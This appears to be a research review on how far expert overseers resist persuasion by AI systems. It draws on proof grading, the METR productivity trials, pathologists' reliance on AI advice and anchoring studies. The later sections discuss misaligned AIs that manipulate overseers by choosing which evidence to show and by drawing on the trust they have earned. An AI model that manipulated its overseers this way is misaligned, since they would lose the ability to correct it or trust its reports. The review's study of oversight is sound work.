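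*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used these reports to build a test for automatic checkers. Of the 16 proofs it kept, 13 were flawed, with 24 separate errors after merging those that several referees reported. So referees working on the same proof often found the same mistakes, which suggests that their objections weren't a matter of taste. They may still have missed some errors. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which compared human graders with an automatic one on 840 AI solutions, suggests that the automatic grader may detect details that people overlook.

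The referees worked in unusually favourable conditions, since they met in person for two days, had only a few solutions each and knew that errors were likely. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a less favourable hypothetical case, in which an AI writes 100 papers a day and 99 of them are correct. A mathematician would spend nearly all her time confirming correct work and might still miss the one subtle error. The reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that she would also trust the flawed paper more because the others had been right. The third round of First Proof, in October 2026, was meant to change the systems' incentives. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could lose points, while a blank page or an openly partial result scored zero, so a system had to consider the time a referee would waste on a bad proof.

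Some mathematicians have judged an AI's criticisms of proofs as well as the proofs themselves. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged errors in 29 AI-written proofs. Experts reviewed all 29 claims and confirmed 26. They overruled the other three because the AI judge had compared the proof with a longer human version and wrongly marked a case as missing, when the proof had shown exactly what the question asked for.

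This is one of the few studies where specialists evaluated an AI's claims in their own subject and the AI was sometimes wrong. The experts didn't simply accept its verdict. But the other 26 claims may have been easy to confirm, and there is no way to know whether the experts accepted any false alarms among them. A stronger test would have included false claims that the experimenters wrote to sound plausible.

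*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) provides some evidence on whether an AI's criticisms sway human judges. Its judges labelled AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect, and after several hundred proofs they began to see summaries of possible problems written by the model o4-mini. The judges said the summaries made them faster and more accurate. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts didn't change significantly, which the researchers took as a sign that the summaries hadn't biased them.

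The lack of a significant change in agreement with o4-mini is at most weak evidence against strong deference, and it doesn't measure discrimination. The comparison was between earlier and later proofs, not randomized groups, and a small bias could have gone undetected. It is also unclear whether the judges became more accurate, because agreement should have risen if the summaries had helped them catch errors that o4-mini also noticed.

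### Authors who graded AI answers to their own research questions

Researchers who have just spent months on a question may be the best judges of other research on it. Kirgis and colleagues relied on such researchers in what they call shadow evaluations. They took two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS and gave the central question of each to an AI system running Claude Opus 4.8. The system had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with six days, $3,000 for its own computation and additional computing power for experiments. One of the original authors reviewed the AI's paper in one case, and two did in the other.

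The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They rated their confidence in these verdicts 4 and 5 out of 5. The AI system had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, but it was weak at deciding what to test and what the results meant.

One question was how to detect when a model for tables is given data that differ from its training data. The AI system tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". He knew the question well enough to see that a few failed attempts prove very little. The researcher would need the same kind of judgement if her AI system argued that leaked questions couldn't explain the improvement because three checks had found no leak.

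AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems. The system could send its drafts to other AI tools, and one review pointed out that failing with six hand-designed measures didn't prove that nothing would work. But the AI reviews listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the system responded by adding caveats. The human experts were better at recognising which faults were fatal. If this holds more generally, a specialist's main advantage may be in weighing objections rather than finding them. That skill would also help her with a long memo.

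Both papers were bad, so the two rejections don't prove that experts see through AI arguments. An expert who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewers, and it applies equally to the human ones. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. So the result fits both general resistance and an ability to tell good papers from bad.

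The details of the reviews are some evidence that the authors were telling good work from bad. They praised the literature reviews, thought the system's initial ideas were similar to their own, and found a few minor findings interesting. One gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality. Someone who simply disliked AI research would probably have been less generous.

*IMProofBench* (2025) also had people grade AI answers to their own questions, which were research-level mathematics problems. They found logical errors in 40% of the responses from Claude Opus 4.6, but they also judged that GPT-5.4 offered insights useful to an expert in about 60% of its attempts. So people who know a question well don't seem to dismiss AI work on it automatically. But these graders already knew a solution, which made their job much easier than overseeing an AI system that is working on an unsolved problem.

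The AI system in the shadow evaluations was also a weak persuader. Its papers were dense and full of caveats, and it couldn't respond to the reviews. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had misrepresented its results to make them look better. A researcher who correctly rejects a badly written paper that admits its weaknesses might do worse at judging a clear, confident one with the same flaw. Programmers did worse at judging answers when a model had learned to write wrong ones that looked right, and radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in their own specialty.

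## Whether experts notice when they have been swayed

The researchers who rejected the AI-written papers in the shadow evaluations were very sure of their verdicts and gave good reasons for them. But a specialist can be sure of a verdict without knowing how much an AI's argument influenced it. Psychologists have long suspected that people overrate their resistance to influence, and experts may do so too, since they have more reason than most to consider themselves resistant.

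Testing whether experts notice when they have been swayed requires comparing their own estimates of how much something influences them with its measured effect. An experiment that measures only the effect can show that experts are persuadable but not whether they know it, and a survey of their estimates can show that they think they are resistant but not whether they are right.

The comparison works for groups but not for individuals. If the researcher who stopped the filtering experiments resumes them after reading the AI's memo, she will know that she changed her mind, but she can't know what she would have decided without the memo. She might sincerely say that the data convinced her, even if the AI changed her mind by choosing which data to include.

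### Estate agents and doctors

The clearest case of experts denying an influence comes from a 1987 study in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information except for the listing price. According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw a listing price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and agents who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. A $30,000 difference in listing price therefore moved their valuations by $14,550, or about 49% of that difference. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the percentage the anchoring index.

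Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) describes a study of how a house's listing price affected valuations by real-estate agents and students. The agents insisted that the listing price had not affected them, while the students, who were only slightly more influenced, admitted that it had. Because the study measured the effect in the same agents who denied it, it is good evidence that experts can be wrong about what influences them.

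Relying on the listing price may still have been reasonable, because sellers usually set it with some knowledge of the market. The agents' error was denying that they used it. A listing price also isn't an argument, and an agent may notice its influence less easily than she would notice that a two-page memo had changed her mind.

A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents and 86% for students, and described the agents as overconfident. In that experiment, expertise reduced the anchor's influence, but most of it remained.

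Experts seem to notice some attempts to influence them. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* reports that a more precise asking price has a stronger effect on amateurs, but a highly precise one, such as €978,781.63 for a house, can backfire with experts. Someone who knows how sellers normally set prices may find such a price odd. Similarly, the researcher might distrust a memo that gave an implausibly precise number of leaked questions, but still miss a more ordinary-looking error.

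The best-known evidence about doctors is a survey of their beliefs, *Of principles and pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001). It asked 117 first- and second-year residents in internal medicine, who are doctors still in training, about gifts and promotions from drug companies, and 105 replied. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, reports that 39% said promotions influenced their own prescribing, while 84% thought promotions influenced other physicians.

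These answers are consistent. If promotions influence four doctors in ten, a resident can correctly say that they influence other doctors but not him. The answers would show an illusion only if promotions changed the prescribing of clearly more than 39% of the residents, and the survey didn't measure prescribing.

Another study measured what doctors did. According to Psychiatric News' *Sample Availability May Affect Residents' Medication Choice*, a Minneapolis clinic randomly assigned 29 residents to have access to a cabinet of free drug samples or not. The results suggest that access affected which medications they chose, even though nearly all the residents reported no contact with drug company representatives in the clinic. But a doctor may have good reason to choose a free sample for a patient who can't afford a prescription. Together, the two studies make it plausible that doctors underestimate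 the influence of drug companies, but they can't show that any particular group of doctors does, because they covered different doctors and different forms of promotion.

### Showing people that they were fooled

*Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) tested whether people resist persuasion better once they know it works on them. The researchers taught students to tell advertisements that cite a genuine authority from those that use an authority with no relevant expertise. After the training, the students found the misleading advertisements less persuasive and the legitimate ones more persuasive. In the last of the three experiments, students resisted misleading advertisements most after the researchers showed them that such an advertisement had already worked on them.

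Unlike the survey of residents, this work measured an effect, which was how persuasive the students found the advertisements. But students judging advertisements differ greatly from specialists judging research. The result still fits with the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people became more cautious about an always-wrong adviser only if they learned the right answers. A company could try something similar by sending overseers some memos with a known flaw and telling them afterwards which ones they had accepted. It would also need to check that they didn't start rejecting sound memos.

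### Feeling like an expert

Some psychologists have studied the effects of feeling like an expert separately from the effects of being one. In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed that social norms entitle experts to be relatively dogmatic, and that people who feel like experts therefore become less open to other views. They called this the earned dogmatism effect. In some of their experiments, they gave participants an easy or a difficult quiz to make them feel more or less expert, then asked how open-minded they were.

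Robert Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated some of the experiments and found that feeling expert made people say they were less open-minded, but only when he used certain methods to make them feel that way. Even then, the effect is weak evidence about researchers. Answering a few easy questions can make someone feel knowledgeable for a few minutes, but it doesn't give them ten years of training, and people who say they are less open-minded may still accept a good argument.

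Feeling like an expert can also lead people to accept things they should question. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how familiar they were with a list of terms, some of them made up. People who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of financial concepts that don't exist, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning people that some terms were made up didn't weaken this link. Making people more confident in their knowledge of geography also made them more likely to say they knew places that don't exist.

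This suggests a danger other than dogmatism. A dogmatic specialist rejects the memo too quickly, while one who overestimates her knowledge might read the name of an invented statistical test and assume she has seen it before. The same person could make both mistakes, depending on whether the claim fits her view. Atir and colleagues measured what people claimed to know, not whether they changed their minds, so it is unknown how often this would lead a specialist to accept a wrong argument.

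Working with a knowledgeable AI system could add to the problem. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) cites an experiment by Sloman and Rabb in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better when they read that experts fully understood it, perhaps because people confuse others' knowledge with their own. If this also happens with AI, the researcher might feel that she understands the 300 experiments in the logs partly because the system that ran them seems to understand them.

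### Developers who thought AI was making them faster

The best measurement of experts misjudging how AI affects their work is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task.

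Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. They adjusted for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be and found S = +0.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The table compares this with what people expected.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
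|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter | 46 minutes |
| Developers, after the study | 20% shorter | 48 minutes |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter | 37 minutes |
| 34 economists | 39% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Measured | 19% longer | 71 minutes |

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about whether AI saved time, and many hours of using it hardly changed their estimate. They weren't uncritical of it, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the code it generated. The machine learning experts, who presumably knew more about AI than most people, were further off than the developers, although they were forecasting the effect on other people's work.

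One likely reason is that each developer did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, the researcher never sees what she would have concluded without the memo. Another possibility is that AI made the work feel easier, as some developers said, and they mistook ease for speed. If so, an overseer might think she has checked a clearly written memo thoroughly because it was easy to read.

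The trial measured productivity, not persuasion. No AI system argued with the developers about how much time it was saving, and they didn't have to defend or give up a judgement. The trial shows that experts can be wrong about AI's effect on work they know well, even straight after doing it. The claim that they would be equally wrong about how an argument affected their opinions is an inference.

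The METR trial was also small and used early 2025 tools. METR (2025) said that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than that AI slows developers down. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new recruits an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

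METR considers these estimates unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the true speedup was probably larger, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

The 18% is close to the 20% that the developers believed in early 2025. A developer who kept that belief would have been wrong at first and then roughly right because the tools had improved, so her later accuracy wouldn't show that she can tell how AI affects her work.

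Developers may have some idea of which tasks AI helps with even when they misjudge its overall effect. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the newer data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The selection problems affect this estimate too.

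### Self-knowledge in experiments with AI arguments

In the AI persuasion experiments described so far, the closest measure to a self-assessment of resistance is the susceptibility questionnaire that Jones and colleagues gave participants in three of their reasoning experiments. It covers traits such as need for cognition, attitude to advertising and the tendency to plan ahead. Across the three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation above average were 3.9 percentage points more likely than average scorers to switch to the adviser's answer.

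People's descriptions of themselves gave only a little information about how easily an AI would persuade them, and within single experiments the link was weak and inconsistent. People also filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, and were not asked to predict their response to an AI. Someone could describe their general habits accurately and still be surprised by how convincing a particular argument is.

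The participants' confidence after the conversations is more direct evidence of whether they noticed an effect. In the third experiment, participants began with the right answer and were 95% confident on average, and the adviser's final answer was wrong. Afterwards, 71% of participants were still right, but their average confidence was 81%. Many had sensibly become less sure, but as a group they still overestimated their accuracy by about ten points.

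In the fourth experiment, the participants were 90% confident on the final question but only 50% right, because the researchers had deliberately included wrong answers. After talking with a human or AI adviser, they were 78% confident and 61% right, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy from 40 points to 17. People who have just heard a counterargument can become better calibrated, although these participants had also learned the right answers to the earlier questions, which probably made them more cautious.

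People can also notice that an argument is weak without drawing a conclusion about who made it. In the third experiment's opening conversations without feedback, the AI won over 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right, but only 48% when it was wrong. Yet an AI that was always wrong had lost no influence by the final conversation, as the switch rates without feedback showed. An overseer could similarly reject three bad arguments from an AI on their merits and still give its fourth the benefit of the doubt.

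Asking people how well they understand AI doesn't seem to be a good way to find out who is protected from persuasion. The tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM* raised participants' self-reported AI literacy and reduced their odds of being persuaded, but the analysis found no sign that higher self-reported literacy or changes in trust in AI explained the protection. Something else may have protected them, or the ratings may have measured their understanding poorly. In the British debater study, too, people barely noticed when their partner's claims were inaccurate. Most of these participants were students or members of the public, so it's unclear how much specialists notice in their own field.

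### Overconfident and still hard to persuade

How well a specialist predicts her own resistance to persuasion is a poor guide to whether she makes good decisions. Overrating that resistance is dangerous only when the arguments that persuade her are wrong. Suppose the AI sends a researcher ten memos that disagree with her, and eight of them are right. If she expects to reject all ten and does, her forecast is perfect, but she makes eight mistakes. A colleague who also expects to reject all ten but accepts only the eight correct ones makes no mistakes, despite badly overrating her resistance.

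Experts can also be too confident in their reasons and hard to persuade. The neuroscience experts described earlier marked down sound explanations because they contained irrelevant material, and many peer reviewers kept their scores after a rebuttal. Similarly, when psychologists read the results of attempts to replicate well-known findings in their field, they change their beliefs in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants, whether it should raise or lower their confidence. An overseer makes the same mistake when she rejects a sound argument from an AI.

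*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* found that people who felt ignorant were more open to what economists thought. By analogy, a specialist who feels well informed may be less willing to listen to an AI that has found something she missed. But the people in those experiments were laypeople hearing from experts, so being more receptive was usually the right response. Making an overseer less sure of her knowledge may help her accept an AI's correct arguments, but it would also make her more receptive to its wrong ones.

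The developers in the METR trial gave AI too much credit for helping them, which is the opposite of the mistake that earned dogmatism predicts. They were skilled and worked in a familiar field, yet they kept expecting the tools to save time. A specialist can therefore be both too sure of her own opinions and too impressed by AI. Which tendency affects a decision may depend on whether the AI is challenging a conclusion she has already defended or offering to do work she would like to avoid.

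Before opening each memo, the researcher could write down her decision, how likely she thinks she is to reverse it, and which results would justify reversing it. If she expects to reverse one decision in twenty but reverses one in four, she is easier to persuade than she thinks. To find out whether that is a problem, she would also have to rerun some of the disputed experiments, including some where she rejected the AI's argument.

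## What changes when the argument is about a research decision

Whether being easily persuaded would harm the researcher depends on how often she is right when she and the AI disagree, and on whether she gives way more readily when she is wrong. A research dispute differs from a quiz in several ways that affect both.

### When giving way helps

Suppose an AI argues against 100 of an overseer's decisions, 80 of which were right. The nearest figures for how often she would change her mind come from the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people who were 90% confident gave up a right answer in about 60% of conversations and corrected a wrong one in about 77%. At those rates, she would keep 32 of her 80 right decisions and correct about 15 of her 20 wrong ones, leaving her with about 47 correct decisions instead of 80.

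The general formula is

correct decisions afterwards = r(1 − g) + (1 − r)c

where r is the share of disputed decisions on which she starts out right, g is the share of her right decisions that she gives up, and c is the share of her wrong decisions that she corrects. The AI's arguments leave her better off only if she corrects more decisions than she spoils, so (1 − r)c has to be larger than rg. That is the same as saying that r has to be below c / (c + g). With c at 77 and g at 60, the break-even point is 77/137, or about 56%. An overseer who is right in more than 56% of disputes would do better to ignore the AI altogether.

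The table applies the formula to the same 100 decisions, of which 80 were right at the start.

| Overseer | Gives up a right decision | Corrects a wrong decision | Correct decisions afterwards | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches as often as the participants | 60% | 77% | 47.4 | 56% |
| Switches half as often in both cases | 30% | 38.5% | 63.7 | 56% |
| Gives up half as many right decisions | 30% | 77% | 71.4 | 72% |
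| Gives up a quarter as many right decisions | 15% | 77% | 83.4 | 84% |

If an overseer switches half as often, both when she is right and when she is wrong, she is showing general resistance. This halves her loss, from 32.6 decisions to 16.3, but she would still do better to ignore the AI because the break-even point stays the same. Discrimination, which means giving up fewer right decisions while correcting just as many wrong ones, changes the break-even point. An overseer who is right in 80% of disputes gains from listening only if she is more than four times as likely to switch when she is wrong as when she is right. In the reasoning experiments, the ratio was about 1.3.

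The break-even point stays the same only if resistance cuts both rates by the same proportion. If resistance takes 20 points off each, leaving 40% and 57%, the break-even point rises slightly, to 59%. The formula also weights both errors equally. If giving up a right decision does three times as much harm as sticking to a wrong one, listening helps only if she is right in fewer than about 30% of disputes.

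The 60% and 77% come from students and paid online participants, and specialists' rates could be very different. The formula works for any rates, so it helps to ask which of r, g and c each feature of research oversight changes.

### Firm views

The researcher's firm view should make her switch less often, but the evidence from doctors suggests that experts still give an AI's opinion a lot of weight.

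Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone and then, after a break of two weeks, estimated again with an AI's prediction in front of them. Researchers often measure the influence of such advice with

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

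If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI predicts 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. According to earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. In a related statistical model, the pathologists' own first estimates counted for only slightly more than the AI's predictions.

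That isn't necessarily a bias, since the average of two independent estimates is often more accurate than either one alone. But the researcher can't average "stop" and "resume", and she may have defended her decision that morning, whereas the pathologists had two weeks to forget their first estimates. The experiment therefore probably overstates how far she would move.

Pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, and so did those who were more confident when working alone. Reliance includes following good advice, so this is better evidence that they resisted advice in general than that they could tell good advice from bad. Across 560 estimates, the pathologists changed 38 from correct to wrong after seeing the AI's advice, and 29 from wrong to correct. Their average accuracy still improved, presumably because many wrong estimates moved closer to the truth without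 becoming correct, which can't happen with a yes-or-no decision.

### A test she can run

Jones and colleagues told people not to use outside sources and excluded 25 who admitted using them. Those 25 behaved much as an overseer of AI research should, since an overseer can test a disputed claim.

No experiment has measured how such a test changes how much an AI's argument influences a specialist, so its effect is inferred from the formula. Suppose the overseer is convinced by the AI as often as the participants were, but never reverses a decision without a decisive test. The AI convinces her in 63.4 of the 100 disputes. With the tests, she keeps the 48 right decisions she would have given up and still makes the 15.4 corrections, so she ends with 95.4 correct decisions instead of 47.4.

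Under this rule, being easy to persuade is an advantage. An overseer who switches half as often would run only about 32 tests but end with 87.7 correct decisions, because she would dismiss more of the AI's good arguments without testing them. If she has the resources to run tests, the AI's arguments are useful as suggestions about what to test.

The test has to be independent of the AI making the argument. If that AI writes the new test questions, runs the models and reports the result, the overseer is still relying on its account. Some disputes also have no decisive test. New questions can show whether the improvement is real, but not whether it is worth another month of computing time. For that, she has to rely on her judgement of the argument.

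### Feedback that comes late or not at all

In the reasoning experiments, a bad record reduced an adviser's influence only when participants learned the right answer after each conversation. Research feedback lies between an immediate answer and none. A failed experiment may take months to show that an argument was wrong, and by then the failure may have several other possible explanations. If the overseer resumes the experiments because of a bad argument, the results may eventually expose it, but if she rejects a good argument, the experiments never run and she doesn't find out. She could therefore become more suspicious of the AI's recommendations to continue without learning that some of her refusals were mistakes. This too is an inference, since the reasoning experiments gave feedback on every answer or on none.

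A specialist may need less feedback than a student, however. Jones and colleagues cite two older studies in which people learned how good an adviser was without being told the answers. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, participants guessed the years of historical events and saw an adviser's guesses. They may have used what they already knew to spot absurd guesses, just as someone might reject 1450 as the date of the US constitution. An overseer could likewise spot an absurd claim about how much filtering usually improves a model.

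The other study, by Pescetelli and Yeung, found that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This works well for someone who is usually right, because agreement with her is then evidence of accuracy. Jones and colleagues chose questions that participants had got wrong half the time, so agreement was no evidence of accuracy, and their results may understate how well an expert can judge an adviser. But if most people in a field share a mistake, an AI that has learned from their papers will agree with the overseer about it, and she will trust the AI more than she should.

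### An AI that knows more on some points

If the AI knows more than the overseer, she will be wrong in more of their disputes. With two options and independent errors, the relation is

odds that she is right in a dispute = her odds of being right / the AI's odds of being right

An overseer who is right on 90% of decisions has 9 to 1 odds of being right. If the AI is right on 69%, its odds are about 2.25 to 1, and she is right in four of every five disputes, as in the example above. If the AI is also right on 90%, she is right in only half of their disputes. If she switched at the participants' rates, listening to the AI would raise her share of correct decisions in those disputes from 50% to 58.5%. So a readiness to be persuaded that hurts her with one system can help her with its successor.

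Independent errors are a strong assumption, and both her accuracy and the AI's vary with the kind of question. The AI probably knows better than she does what is in 300 sets of logs, but in the shadow evaluations, AI systems were much weaker at judging what their results meant. She should therefore defer to the AI more readily about what the logs contain than about whether leaked questions could explain an improvement, although a single memo may include both kinds of claim.

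The human advisers in the reasoning experiments provide some evidence on whether honest mistakes are harder to catch than deliberate ones. In the final conversations, advisers who argued against their own original answer succeeded 74% of the time when defending the truth and 26% when defending a falsehood. Those who argued for their own answer succeeded 56% and 43% of the time, a gap small enough to be due to chance. People seem to be worse at defending what they think is false.

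If the same is true of language models, the break-even point against an honestly mistaken AI would be below 56%. Nobody has tested whether this finding about human advisers applies to AI systems, and GPT-5 never gave up a false position in the same experiment.

### The edge of a specialism

The researcher knows a lot about leaked test questions, but the AI's memo may depend on a statistical method that she learned last month. Unsure participants in the reasoning experiments switched to the AI's answer a little over 80% of the time, whether or not it was right. If an overseer does the same and starts out right in 60% of such disputes, she ends up right in 44%.

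Doctors show a similar pattern. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a computer disagreed with it. An overseer at the edge of her field is like the less experienced physician, so she will probably be easier to persuade there and worse at telling good arguments from bad.

This is an inference and could be wrong, because a specialist who knows she has left her field may call in a colleague, whereas a novice might not know whom to ask. The danger is greatest when the memo uses familiar words for an unfamiliar method, so that she doesn't notice she has left her field and stays as confident as before.

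### Months of working together

An overseer who works with the same system every day for a year may learn which patterns in its output precede mistakes, such as reporting averages when individual runs give conflicting results. That would make her better at telling its correct claims from its incorrect ones.

But months of good work would also make the overseer more inclined to accept the system's next argument, which is reasonable if its record is a fair guide to the case in front of her. The reasoning experiments can't show how a year of working with the system would affect her, because each participant had only five short conversations in one session. A company may also replace the model behind the system every few months, and she might trust the new model because of the old one's record.

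An overseer may follow an AI system's advice even after noticing that the system is unreliable. In the first reasoning experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 on whether they would follow its advice in real life. But 61% of them followed its advice on the final question, where they were unsure of their own answer.

### Time pressure

Time pressure probably makes experts easier to persuade. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a time limit on half of the images. The pathologists didn't abandon correct estimates for wrong ones more often under the limit, but their errors were larger when they did. They also gave the AI's prediction more weight.

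An earlier experiment by the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), also found that time pressure made pathologists less confident and more reliant on the AI. Under time pressure, whether they followed the AI's estimate depended less on how closely it matched their own. They therefore showed less confirmation bias, but someone who accepts advice whether or not it fits what she knows has also stopped using her knowledge to check it.

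Rosbach and colleagues cite two studies from other fields, one that found people depended more on automation under time pressure and one that found they depended less, and suggest that the task explains the difference. The pathologists' time limit also applied only to single images. The researcher is more likely to have an afternoon, which is enough time to check some of the claims in a long memo but not all. If the AI writes faster than she can read, she will be under time pressure even without a deadline.

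### What researchers expect of advanced AI

Researchers disagree about whether more capable AI systems will be able to persuade the people who oversee them. Most of the public argument is about voters and politicians, so applying it to people who oversee AI research requires a further inference.

Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, called the comparison with debaters and canvassers "definitive" in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*, and concluded that AI systems are now better than people at persuasion through text. That is a fair reading of the study, but we can infer little from it about how well an overseer will resist persuasion.

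Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known doubters, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They reason that human intelligence includes the ability to use tools, so AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They also expect people and organisations to keep control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. On this view, an overseer with good tools for checking should be able to match an AI in an argument.

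*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. In the debater study, an AI did out-persuade trained people, but participants were asked to give up at most part of a £1 bonus, so the study hardly tested whether AI can persuade people to act against their interests. That may also be the wrong test for an overseer, because she wants the research to go well and the AI presents its memo as helping with that. If the memo persuades her to give up a right decision, she acts against her interests without knowing it, so wanting to protect them doesn't help her.

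Cody Rushing builds his case on this point in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026. He imagines AI systems that outperform people at every task they can do remotely and have goals their users don't share. Believing such an AI will usually be in a person's interest, he writes, because it has so often been right, whereas most people picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. The AI also chooses what the person sees, so it can mislead by emphasising some evidence and leaving out the rest. People who insist on checking everything will work more slowly and may lose out to those who don't.

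Rushing's main example is a politician whose AI turns him against a trusted adviser, but his reasons carry over fairly well to research. An overseer also has a system with a good record, relies on it to summarise more results than she can read, and competes with teams that may check less. Rushing doesn't expect AI to be able to convince people of absurdities such as 1 + 1 = 3. But the claim that an improvement isn't due to leaked questions is not absurd, because such claims are often true.

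A commenter on the post objected that AI systems would be much like human technical advisers, who often have biases and some influence but are not extremely persuasive. The commenter expected the problem to stay manageable as long as decision makers could still understand the issues, and thought "temptation to defer" described Rushing's worry better than "persuasion". Rushing replied that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive, because most of its influence would come from the trust it had earned and its control over information.

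On the commenter's account, specialists should be among the last people to lose control, because they understand the issues best. Expertise would protect the researcher until she could no longer understand the AI's work, and then the protection might disappear quickly. On Rushing's account, the researcher could understand every sentence of the memo and still be misled by what it left out. In both accounts, the quality of the AI's rhetoric matters less than many people assume. If they are right, giving an overseer the logs and enough time to read them would help her more than limiting how persuasively an AI may write.

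*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is more pessimistic. It argues that an AI only slightly better than people at persuasion could gain a great deal of power, partly because existing systems can already exploit human weaknesses. A comment on the post suggests that AI may have less room to outdo humans, because persuading others has long affected how many children people have, so evolution may have already made humans very good at it. That argument is stronger for charm and social pressure than for technical disputes, because evolution is unlikely to have prepared anyone to judge a long list of claims about training data.
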